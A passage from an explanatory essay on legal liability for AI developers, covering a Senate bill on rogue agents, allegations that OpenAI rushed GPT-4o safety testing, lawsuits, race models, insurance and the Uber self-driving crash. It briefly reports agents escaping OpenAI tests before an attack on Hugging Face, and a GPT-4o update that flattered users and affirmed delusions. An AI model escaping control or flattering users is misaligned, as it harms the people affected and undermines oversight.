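Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley had introduced the bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, by 1 October. The bill is separate from the product liability bill that Hawley introduced with Durbin.

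Existing law already covers a criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank, because the criminal intends the break-in and the agent is only the tool. The bill would matter most when nobody gave such an order. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley imagined a recklessly made agent crashing a hospital's emergency department or shutting down a bank, and said that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

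Recklessness is a reasonable standard for serious penalties. Developers that ignored their own alarms could face criminal liability, without making criminals of those whose careful tests went wrong in ways nobody expected. But recklessness depends on awareness. If the people who resumed OpenAI's tests didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May and June, they may not have been reckless. A company with poor internal communication would then be safer from penalties than one where warnings reach the top. Congress could avoid this by treating a failure to pass on such warnings as recklessness.

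Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that criminal law has a place, but that hacking laws could be limited because they require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders. He thought existing civil law, including state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, could help a good deal. He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which would remove the need to prove what anyone knew.

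Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about China. Rick Scott said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind. President Trump has also urged restraint in regulating the industry. At the White House the day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied in effect that voluntary promises were not enough. Kim is right by Bovens's definition of accountability, since no one can impose a consequence for breaking the commitments.

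The objection about China has some merit. American victims would find it hard to collect damages from a Chinese developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, so a strict rule could cost American companies more than it costs their rivals. This counts more heavily against Ohm's proposal than against Hawley's, because strict liability makes a developer pay even when it was careful.

A developer can avoid recklessness more easily if it stops a test when its staff find that agents are escaping, and finds out why before restarting. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after opening the July incident. After the attack it paused some of its model work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, so it probably lost far more time than it saved by restarting quickly.

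## Have companies cut safety work to release first?

Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" in a newsletter explaining his lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His suit concerns tests inside the company, but most accusations of this kind are about products. The best known concerns GPT-4o, the model OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024.

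The evidence varies in quality. Plaintiffs' complaints contain unproven allegations, and press reports often rely on anonymous employees. Companies' statements tend to flatter them, so an admission that hurts the company deserves more weight than a denial. The best evidence would be a finding by a court or regulator that had heard both sides. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that an AI developer cut safety work to beat a rival.

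### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to show its own new AI products. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it began testing the model. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper anonymously. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three sources told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry through a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks, such as the model helping someone make a weapon. OpenAI fitted these tests into a single week.

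OpenAI partly confirmed this. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged to the Post that the launch had been stressful, as Windows Central reports, but denied that the company had cut corners. Both statements could be true if the team ran every planned test by working very long hours. The report is good evidence that OpenAI rushed its testers, but weaker evidence that they skipped any tests.

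The week also covered only part of the testing. OpenAI said in its safety report that August that outside testers had worked with versions of the model from early March until late June. By that account, outside testing began two months before the launch and continued for six weeks after it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In April 2025, 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would be about whether the company had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

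In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, that Altman brought the launch forward when he learned the date of Google's event, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses). If internal messages confirm these allegations, they would be much stronger evidence than anything in the press.

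So far there is little public evidence that OpenAI cut safety work to release first. The Raines allege that the company compressed months of planned testing into one week, but they qualify this with "according to reports". They also quote William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Saunders had left in February 2024, so he can't have seen the last weeks before the launch from inside the company. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on long-term risks, resigned a few days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was well placed to judge, but his remark is an opinion and does not identify a test that OpenAI skipped.

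The tests rushed through in a week were for catastrophic risks. A model could pass all of them and still respond badly to a teenager in distress, so six months of the same tests might not have helped Adam Raine.

The plaintiffs have better evidence from OpenAI itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published new test scores for GPT-4o. The older model had scored 100% on refusing to give instructions for self-harm when testers asked a single question, but it scored 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single questions before release, although it had designed the model for long conversations. The scores don't prove this, and the new conversations may have been harder in other ways too. But OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

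A team might leave out tests of long conversations to save time, or it might fail to think of them even with plenty of time. The Raines would need the original test plan to show which happened.

The Raines also allege that five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm. Under the new guidelines, the model was to encourage people to seek support and tell them about crisis services, but "not change or quit the conversation". The Raines believe that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking. If they are right, this was a deliberate product decision rather than a result of haste, and another three months of testing might not have changed it.

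OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Altman has defended the company's general approach, saying that it learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Some faults appear only when millions of people use a product, but this approach leaves the first users to bear the risk, and it does not excuse missing a fault that an inexpensive test would have found.

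California's courts are now handling many similar lawsuits against OpenAI together. As of early December 2026, no jury appeared to have heard evidence about how the company tested GPT-4o.

### The state complaints

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and orders to change ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values.

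These suits accuse OpenAI of haste, but mainly to support their primary charge, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify as making unfounded claims of safety. The states also say that whistleblowers had warned OpenAI of the dangers, and that it kept releasing products without enough testing. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, was more direct when she announced her suit, accusing the company of using children as "lab rats" in "a race to be the first or the biggest", according to Opsahl (2026) in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*.

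Florida had put more emphasis on competition in June. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state blames a long list of harms on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". It also alleges that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o to beat Google, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

The complaints overlap too much to count as separate pieces of evidence. The eight states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. A private plaintiff's complaint from June, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), contains the same claim about a single week and the same anonymous remark about the launch party. Much of what the public knows about the testing of GPT-4o still comes from a few people who spoke to one newspaper.

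OpenAI answered the eight states by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It said that "no system can be perfect" and asked for policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This response doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI rushed, because most of these protections came after GPT-4o launched.

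The states may still have an easier task than the Raines. Their claims, like Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public, depend on what the company said and did, not on whether another month of testing would have saved a particular child. If OpenAI promised the public thorough testing and then rushed it, the haste matters even if thorough tests would have found nothing.

### Shorter tests and late documents

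In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing again, which the newspaper's sources blamed on competition. People who had tested its models said they now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and one of them recalled finding some dangerous abilities only after two months. For the new model o3, some testers had less than a week.

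OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident that it had struck a good balance. This is plausible for some tests. A program can ask a model ten thousand questions overnight, while a human expert might need weeks to find an unexpected way to misuse it. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a test was unless we also know whether people or programs did it. The report is still worrying, because the tester's experience with GPT-4 suggests that some dangers take people a long time to find.

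In the same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with harmful or delusional statements. It withdrew the update after four days, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt something was wrong with the model's behaviour before release, but the company went ahead because the automated tests looked good and people who tried the update liked it. It called this the wrong decision. OpenAI did not say that it was racing competitors, and a company under no time pressure could also choose good test results over expert testers' misgivings.

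Outsiders can check another sign of haste themselves. Leading developers usually publish a system card or model card, a document that describes a model's dangers and how the company tested for them. Several have released the model first:

| Model or tool | Release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | Late February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
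| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card at launch | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | About 6 weeks |

Google said the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need its own system card because it was not a frontier model. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late, since the company may have finished them and taken three weeks to write them up. But people were using the model during those weeks and had no way to judge the company's assurances. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety report no later than the release of a new frontier model, so a similar delay could now break the law.

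### Policies that mention competitors

Companies have also made allowances for competition in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for testing and controlling models that could cause severe harm. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The reasoning is sensible as far as it goes. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm than before.

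But two models without strong safeguards can be more dangerous than one, especially if the second is more capable or has many more users. The clause also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards. OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met, so the policy lacks the outside forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version no longer commits it to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become more dangerous, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It now separates the measures it will take alone from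 those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it has promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

These policies are the clearest evidence that competition affects safety commitments, because the companies themselves cite competition as a reason. They are not evidence that either company has skipped a test. A promise to pause matters only if a model fails a test, so a company that drops the promise may run exactly the same tests as before. But if a model does fail, the company is freer to continue. It is also harder to sue, because a plaintiff can no longer compare its conduct with an unconditional promise.

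On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports the main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February change of policy. The signers include computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk. The Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

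The statement damages Anthropic's reputation because so many people signed it, including some who know the field well. It is weaker evidence about safety work, because it gives an opinion about the company's strategy and the signers may not share the same objection. They range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

Anthropic's argument from February also addresses part of the charge. Anthropic would say that a careful company does more good at the front of the race than outside it. That may be true, but every developer can believe it about itself, and if they all do, nobody slows down. The argument would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what would make it stop.

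### Releases that companies held back

Developers have also delayed or restricted releases, sometimes to their considerable disadvantage. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It might otherwise have launched before OpenAI's ChatGPT, which came out that November and won most of the public's attention.

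Companies have since held back releases in more limited ways. OpenAI released GPT-4o but delayed its new voice features for more safety work. In July 2025 it postponed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, to run more tests, because it could not take the weights back after release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software first.

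OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. It announced the delay a day after a US senator wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand information about their security practices, and said it was working to strengthen its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The delay was a form of restraint, but because it followed a public failure, it gives little evidence of what a company would do without the publicity.

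These cases are evidence that developers don't always choose speed. They are most willing to delay when a danger is easy to see or a release can't be reversed. Neither condition applied to GPT-4o's text model in May 2024. It looked like a modest improvement on a product that people already used, and OpenAI could update it at any time.

Some people argue that the market will encourage caution anyway, because a hospital doesn't want a dosing assistant that embarrasses it and a developer with a reputation for accidents will lose customers. OpenAI's flattering update supports this, since users noticed the problem at once and the company withdrew the update within days.

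However, customers can only reward safety they can see. They may notice within ten minutes that a chatbot flatters them, but they can't tell whether its developer spent a week or six months testing whether it would help somebody make a weapon. The victims may not be customers either. Companies advertise their safety, which suggests that customers value it, but they can benefit from the advertising without doing all the work. Investors don't seem to have been put off. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI's value rose from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion in less than four years.

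### Proving that haste caused harm

Suppose a plaintiff proves that a developer cut testing from eight weeks to one because a rival was about to release a model. She still has to prove that the cut caused her injury. Say there is a 60% chance that the missing seven weeks would have revealed the fault, a 70% chance that the company would then have delayed the release to repair it, and an 80% chance that the repair would have prevented her injury. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. She would lose because this is below 50%, even though each step is more likely than not.

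A court might help her with the second step by assuming that the company would have acted with reasonable care, since a company can hardly defend itself by saying that it would have ignored the test result. Her chance then rises to 48%, still just short of what she needs. These figures are invented, and real evidence would rarely be so neat. If her expert runs a test that the company dropped and it reveals the fault, the first figure rises to nearly 100%.

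She would also have trouble proving the motive. Companies choose launch dates for many reasons, including conferences, investors and the cost of keeping a finished model off the market. Launching one day before Google's event is some evidence of a rush, but OpenAI could have chosen the date for publicity long after deciding the model was ready. Negligence law doesn't require proof of motive. Motive matters more for punitive damages, and for anyone who wants to know whether competition is the problem.

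A few ordinary records would answer most of these questions:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The first test plan and every later version, with dates | Whether the company dropped or shortened tests after the launch date moved |
| Hours of expert work and automated tests run on each version of the model | Whether fewer days meant less testing |
| The date of the final version | Whether the company tested the model that it released or an earlier one |
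| Problems still open at release, and why the company accepted them | Whether it knew about the fault |
| Messages about the launch date | Whether a rival's plans were the reason for it |

With these records for twenty or thirty releases from several companies, researchers could compare launches that came just before or after a rival's with other launches. If companies consistently tested less when a rival's launch was close, that would be much better evidence than any single case. No developer publishes these records routinely.

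State officials are trying to obtain internal records from OpenAI. In August 2026 a group of states led by Iowa ordered the company to preserve records of its unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures, according to Forkast. California has had difficulty getting answers. Its Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

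Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI contains 16 requests, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. One is for the names of all the people who have ever voiced worries about safety over a test of a model. Those people could probably say a lot about whether the company hurried.

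## Would the threat of damages slow a race to release?

A developer that must pay for the harm its model does has a reason to test the model properly, but it also has a reason to hurry if a rival is close behind. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also says that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, so these warnings are not an admission that Anthropic has skipped a test.

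### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a mathematical model to work out how much safety would survive such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions.
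4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that is above 1. No team can then do better by changing its own choice, which economists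 call a Nash equilibrium.

If μ is 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
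| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Enmity always increases the risk, and extra teams usually do. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then rarely a weak team taking large risks. The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut its own precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

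These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that there is a single prize and that every precaution slows a team down. In practice, the second company to release an AI system still finds customers, and some safety work improves the product. The finding about knowledge concerns capabilities, so it is not a reason to withhold safety tests. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams.

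The model doesn't include damages, so suppose the team that causes a disaster also loses an amount *d*. When nobody knows any team's capability, the same reasoning gives *s* = (*d* + μ(1 + *d*)/*n*)/(*e* + *d*), again up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1, damages as large as the prize for winning reduce the risk from 80% to 30%. If the team can pay only a quarter of that amount, the risk is still 60%. Damages can therefore slow a race, but only to the extent that companies can pay them.

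### When the harm is larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studies people and companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible bill of $100,000 as a bill of $30,000. Such people and companies engage in risky activities too often and take too little care.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion would gain $2 billion by releasing a model three months early. The early release adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Society's expected loss is 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. But the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 0.5% of $50 billion, or $0.25 billion. Because this is less than the $2 billion gain, the developer releases the model early.

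The developer would have to be worth $400 billion before the expected loss outweighed the gain. Some leading developers are worth more than that, so the threat of ruin might restrain them, though it would not restrain a start-up. But much of their value rests on investors' hope of future profits, which would vanish after a disaster and leave little for the victims. The gain from winning a race may also be much larger than $2 billion.

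The threat of damages is a better deterrent when the developer could afford to pay for the harm. If the early release instead added 15 percentage points to the chance of $20 billion in injuries, the developer's expected loss would be $3 billion and it would wait, assuming the victims could prove their claims.

Shavell also found that the problem is often less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 4.5% if the developer releases early and 4% if it waits. Under strict liability, waiting lowers its expected payment from $2.25 billion to $2 billion. That saves it $0.25 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it would gain by releasing early. Under negligence, a developer that waits has taken proper care and owes nothing, so waiting saves it $2.25 billion, which is more than the gain from releasing early.

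This advantage depends on courts making a careless developer pay for any disaster that follows. If victims had to prove that waiting would probably have prevented the disaster, they would lose, because eight out of nine such disasters would have happened anyway.

### Making rivals pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes increasing the money at stake through "shared residual liability". If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't fully pay for, the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. He modelled the idea on the guaranty associations through which American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that fails.

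Suppose the developer in the example has three rivals, each also worth $50 billion. They could now lose $150 billion between them, so their joint expected loss from the early release is $0.75 billion. Before, they had no financial reason to care about the developer's tests. Friedman expects companies in this position to monitor one another, share safety tools and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

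However, all four companies together are worth $200 billion, a fifth of the harm. Their combined expected loss is $1 billion, still less than the $2 billion gain. The rivals would pay the developer up to $0.75 billion to wait, but the developer would want at least $1.75 billion. It would take eight companies of this size for the combined expected loss to match the gain.

The rivals could still bring about cheaper improvements. Suppose a precaution costing $0.3 billion would halve the added risk. The developer would save only $0.125 billion, so it wouldn't pay for the precaution alone. The four companies together would save $0.5 billion, so the rivals have a reason to help pay for it.

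To monitor one another, the companies would have to share information they normally keep secret. Antitrust law restricts such exchanges between competitors, and an agreement to delay a release would raise even more suspicion. The companies might also race harder if they learned about each other's capabilities as well as their safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. An independent inspector who reported only on safety could reduce both problems.

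The shares are also difficult to set. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from factors like computing power and AI revenue, but these mostly measure a company's size, so a large, careful developer might pay as much as a large, careless one. He does not claim his scheme would be enough by itself, and he would combine it with insurance and other rules.

### Could the law require insurance?

A company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on losses they would never have had to bear. The law can require people to buy insurance anyway, as it does for drivers. If the developer had to insure against the whole $1 trillion and the insurer priced the risk correctly, releasing early would add $5 billion to the premium, so the developer would wait.

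*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that whether compulsory insurance makes people more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. Take someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves them $100 on average. With $500,000 of cover and an insurer that can see how careful they are, the same reduction lowers their premium by $500. But if the insurer can't see this, the premium stays the same whatever they do and the insurer pays for their mistakes, so they may take less care than they would without insurance. Requiring a minimum level of assets can work better in that case, though it excludes small companies whose products may be worth the risk.

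An insurer can check whether an AI developer ran a test, but it is much harder to tell whether the test was any good. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to use in estimating the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds cases where insurers reduced harm and cases where they failed to, and treats competition and the inability to pay as distortions that affect the outcome. Semafor compares AI with cyberattacks, on which insurers lost heavily in the 2010s before raising premiums, narrowing their cover and improving their risk models.

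In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. If the hospital's dosing software came from a small company with such a clause in its policy, the injured patient might win in court but find nobody able to pay. Start-ups are trying to insure the risks that other insurers exclude. An employee of one, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks in an article for LawAI whether the start-ups' checks will spread good practice or become box-ticking.

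The largest developers also have trouble getting enough insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for its lawsuits. Anthropic says in its October filing that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

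Anthropic could pay a very large claim itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so other companies expect much of that money. The money on hand and the share proceeds together would not cover a $1 trillion disaster.

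A realistic policy would therefore make little difference to the developer in the example. With $10 billion of cover, its expected loss from releasing early, including the higher premium, would be $0.3 billion instead of $0.25 billion.

Requiring insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how this happened to tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require ships to have liability insurance. When these tankers lost theirs, they could not unload, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. A legislature might want to ban the most dangerous AI models, but it should do so openly.

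### What nuclear power companies pay

The United States already has a form of shared liability for nuclear accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were unwilling to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. For a serious enough accident, operators also give up some of their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

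Above that limit the industry owes nothing, and Congress has promised only to consider further compensation. The Act therefore guarantees victims some money but writes the judgment-proof problem into law. If a $16 billion limit applied to the hypothetical AI disaster, the early release would cost the whole industry $80 million in expected damages, less than the $250 million that one developer faces without a limit.

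After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from one company's plants to inspect another's. This is encouraging for Friedman's proposal, but the operators also feared that a second accident would turn the public against every reactor in the country. Most of them had regional monopolies at the time, so they lost few customers to each other by slowing down. Government inspectors could also shut down a reactor regardless of its owner's insurance. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no government inspectors have equivalent power over them.

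### Shielding developers from lawsuits

Some proposals would reduce liability instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. To qualify, a developer would need a certificate from a private body, which would set safety standards and audit the developer every year. A government commission would license these bodies. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

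Ball compares AI to the telephone. If a criminal uses a telephone to defraud people, the victims can't sue the telephone company, because nobody could run a network while paying for all the harm its customers do. He also argues that lawsuits are slow, unpredictable and expensive. By the estimates he cites, victims receive about half the money paid out in American injury cases, compared with 85% under the government's scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller one is more to blame.

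Developers might look for the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to choose a strict certifier. But the commission might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits because of one bad audit.

Ball wrote in 2025 that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and started defrauding people, few would dispute that OpenAI should face liability. By that reasoning, his shield would not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The telephone comparison is weaker for a developer that can refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use its model. The shield would also weaken deterrence most where liability works best, on misuse that causes harm the developer could afford to pay for. California legislators considered a similar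 system in 2025, in SB 813, but did not pass it that year.

An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Its threshold is 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The Future of Life Institute's model bill has nearly the same threshold, but would make developers liable even when they were not at fault. The threat of damages does little to prevent a harm that no developer could pay for, which gives the Illinois bill some support. But a published report doesn't prevent such a harm either, and the bill would deny victims whatever the developer could have paid.

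In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish enough about how the tools work and fail. Under the act, the patient who lost his hearing might be able to sue only the doctor and the hospital. Neither the Illinois bill nor the RISE Act appears to have become law by early December 2026.

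Federal law could also preempt, or override, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules that it considered too burdensome. It also wanted to stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law.

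Supporters of overriding state AI laws reasonably object to fifty different sets of rules, which large developers can afford to follow more easily than start-ups. But negligence and most product liability are state law too. If Congress overrode them without creating a federal claim, people injured by AI could be left with no one to sue. The Price-Anderson Act limited nuclear companies' liability but required them to put money aside for victims. Under the AI proposals, developers would only have to obtain certificates or publish information in return for protection.

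## Should named individuals answer for what a model does?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious American transport accidents, she was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

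The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and with each change it discarded its record of her movements. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a crash was coming, then waited another second because Uber had built in a delay to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

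In its 2019 report, the NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency. A prosecutor had already decided there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Nobody faced charges for the decisions about braking and staffing.

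### The moral crumple zone

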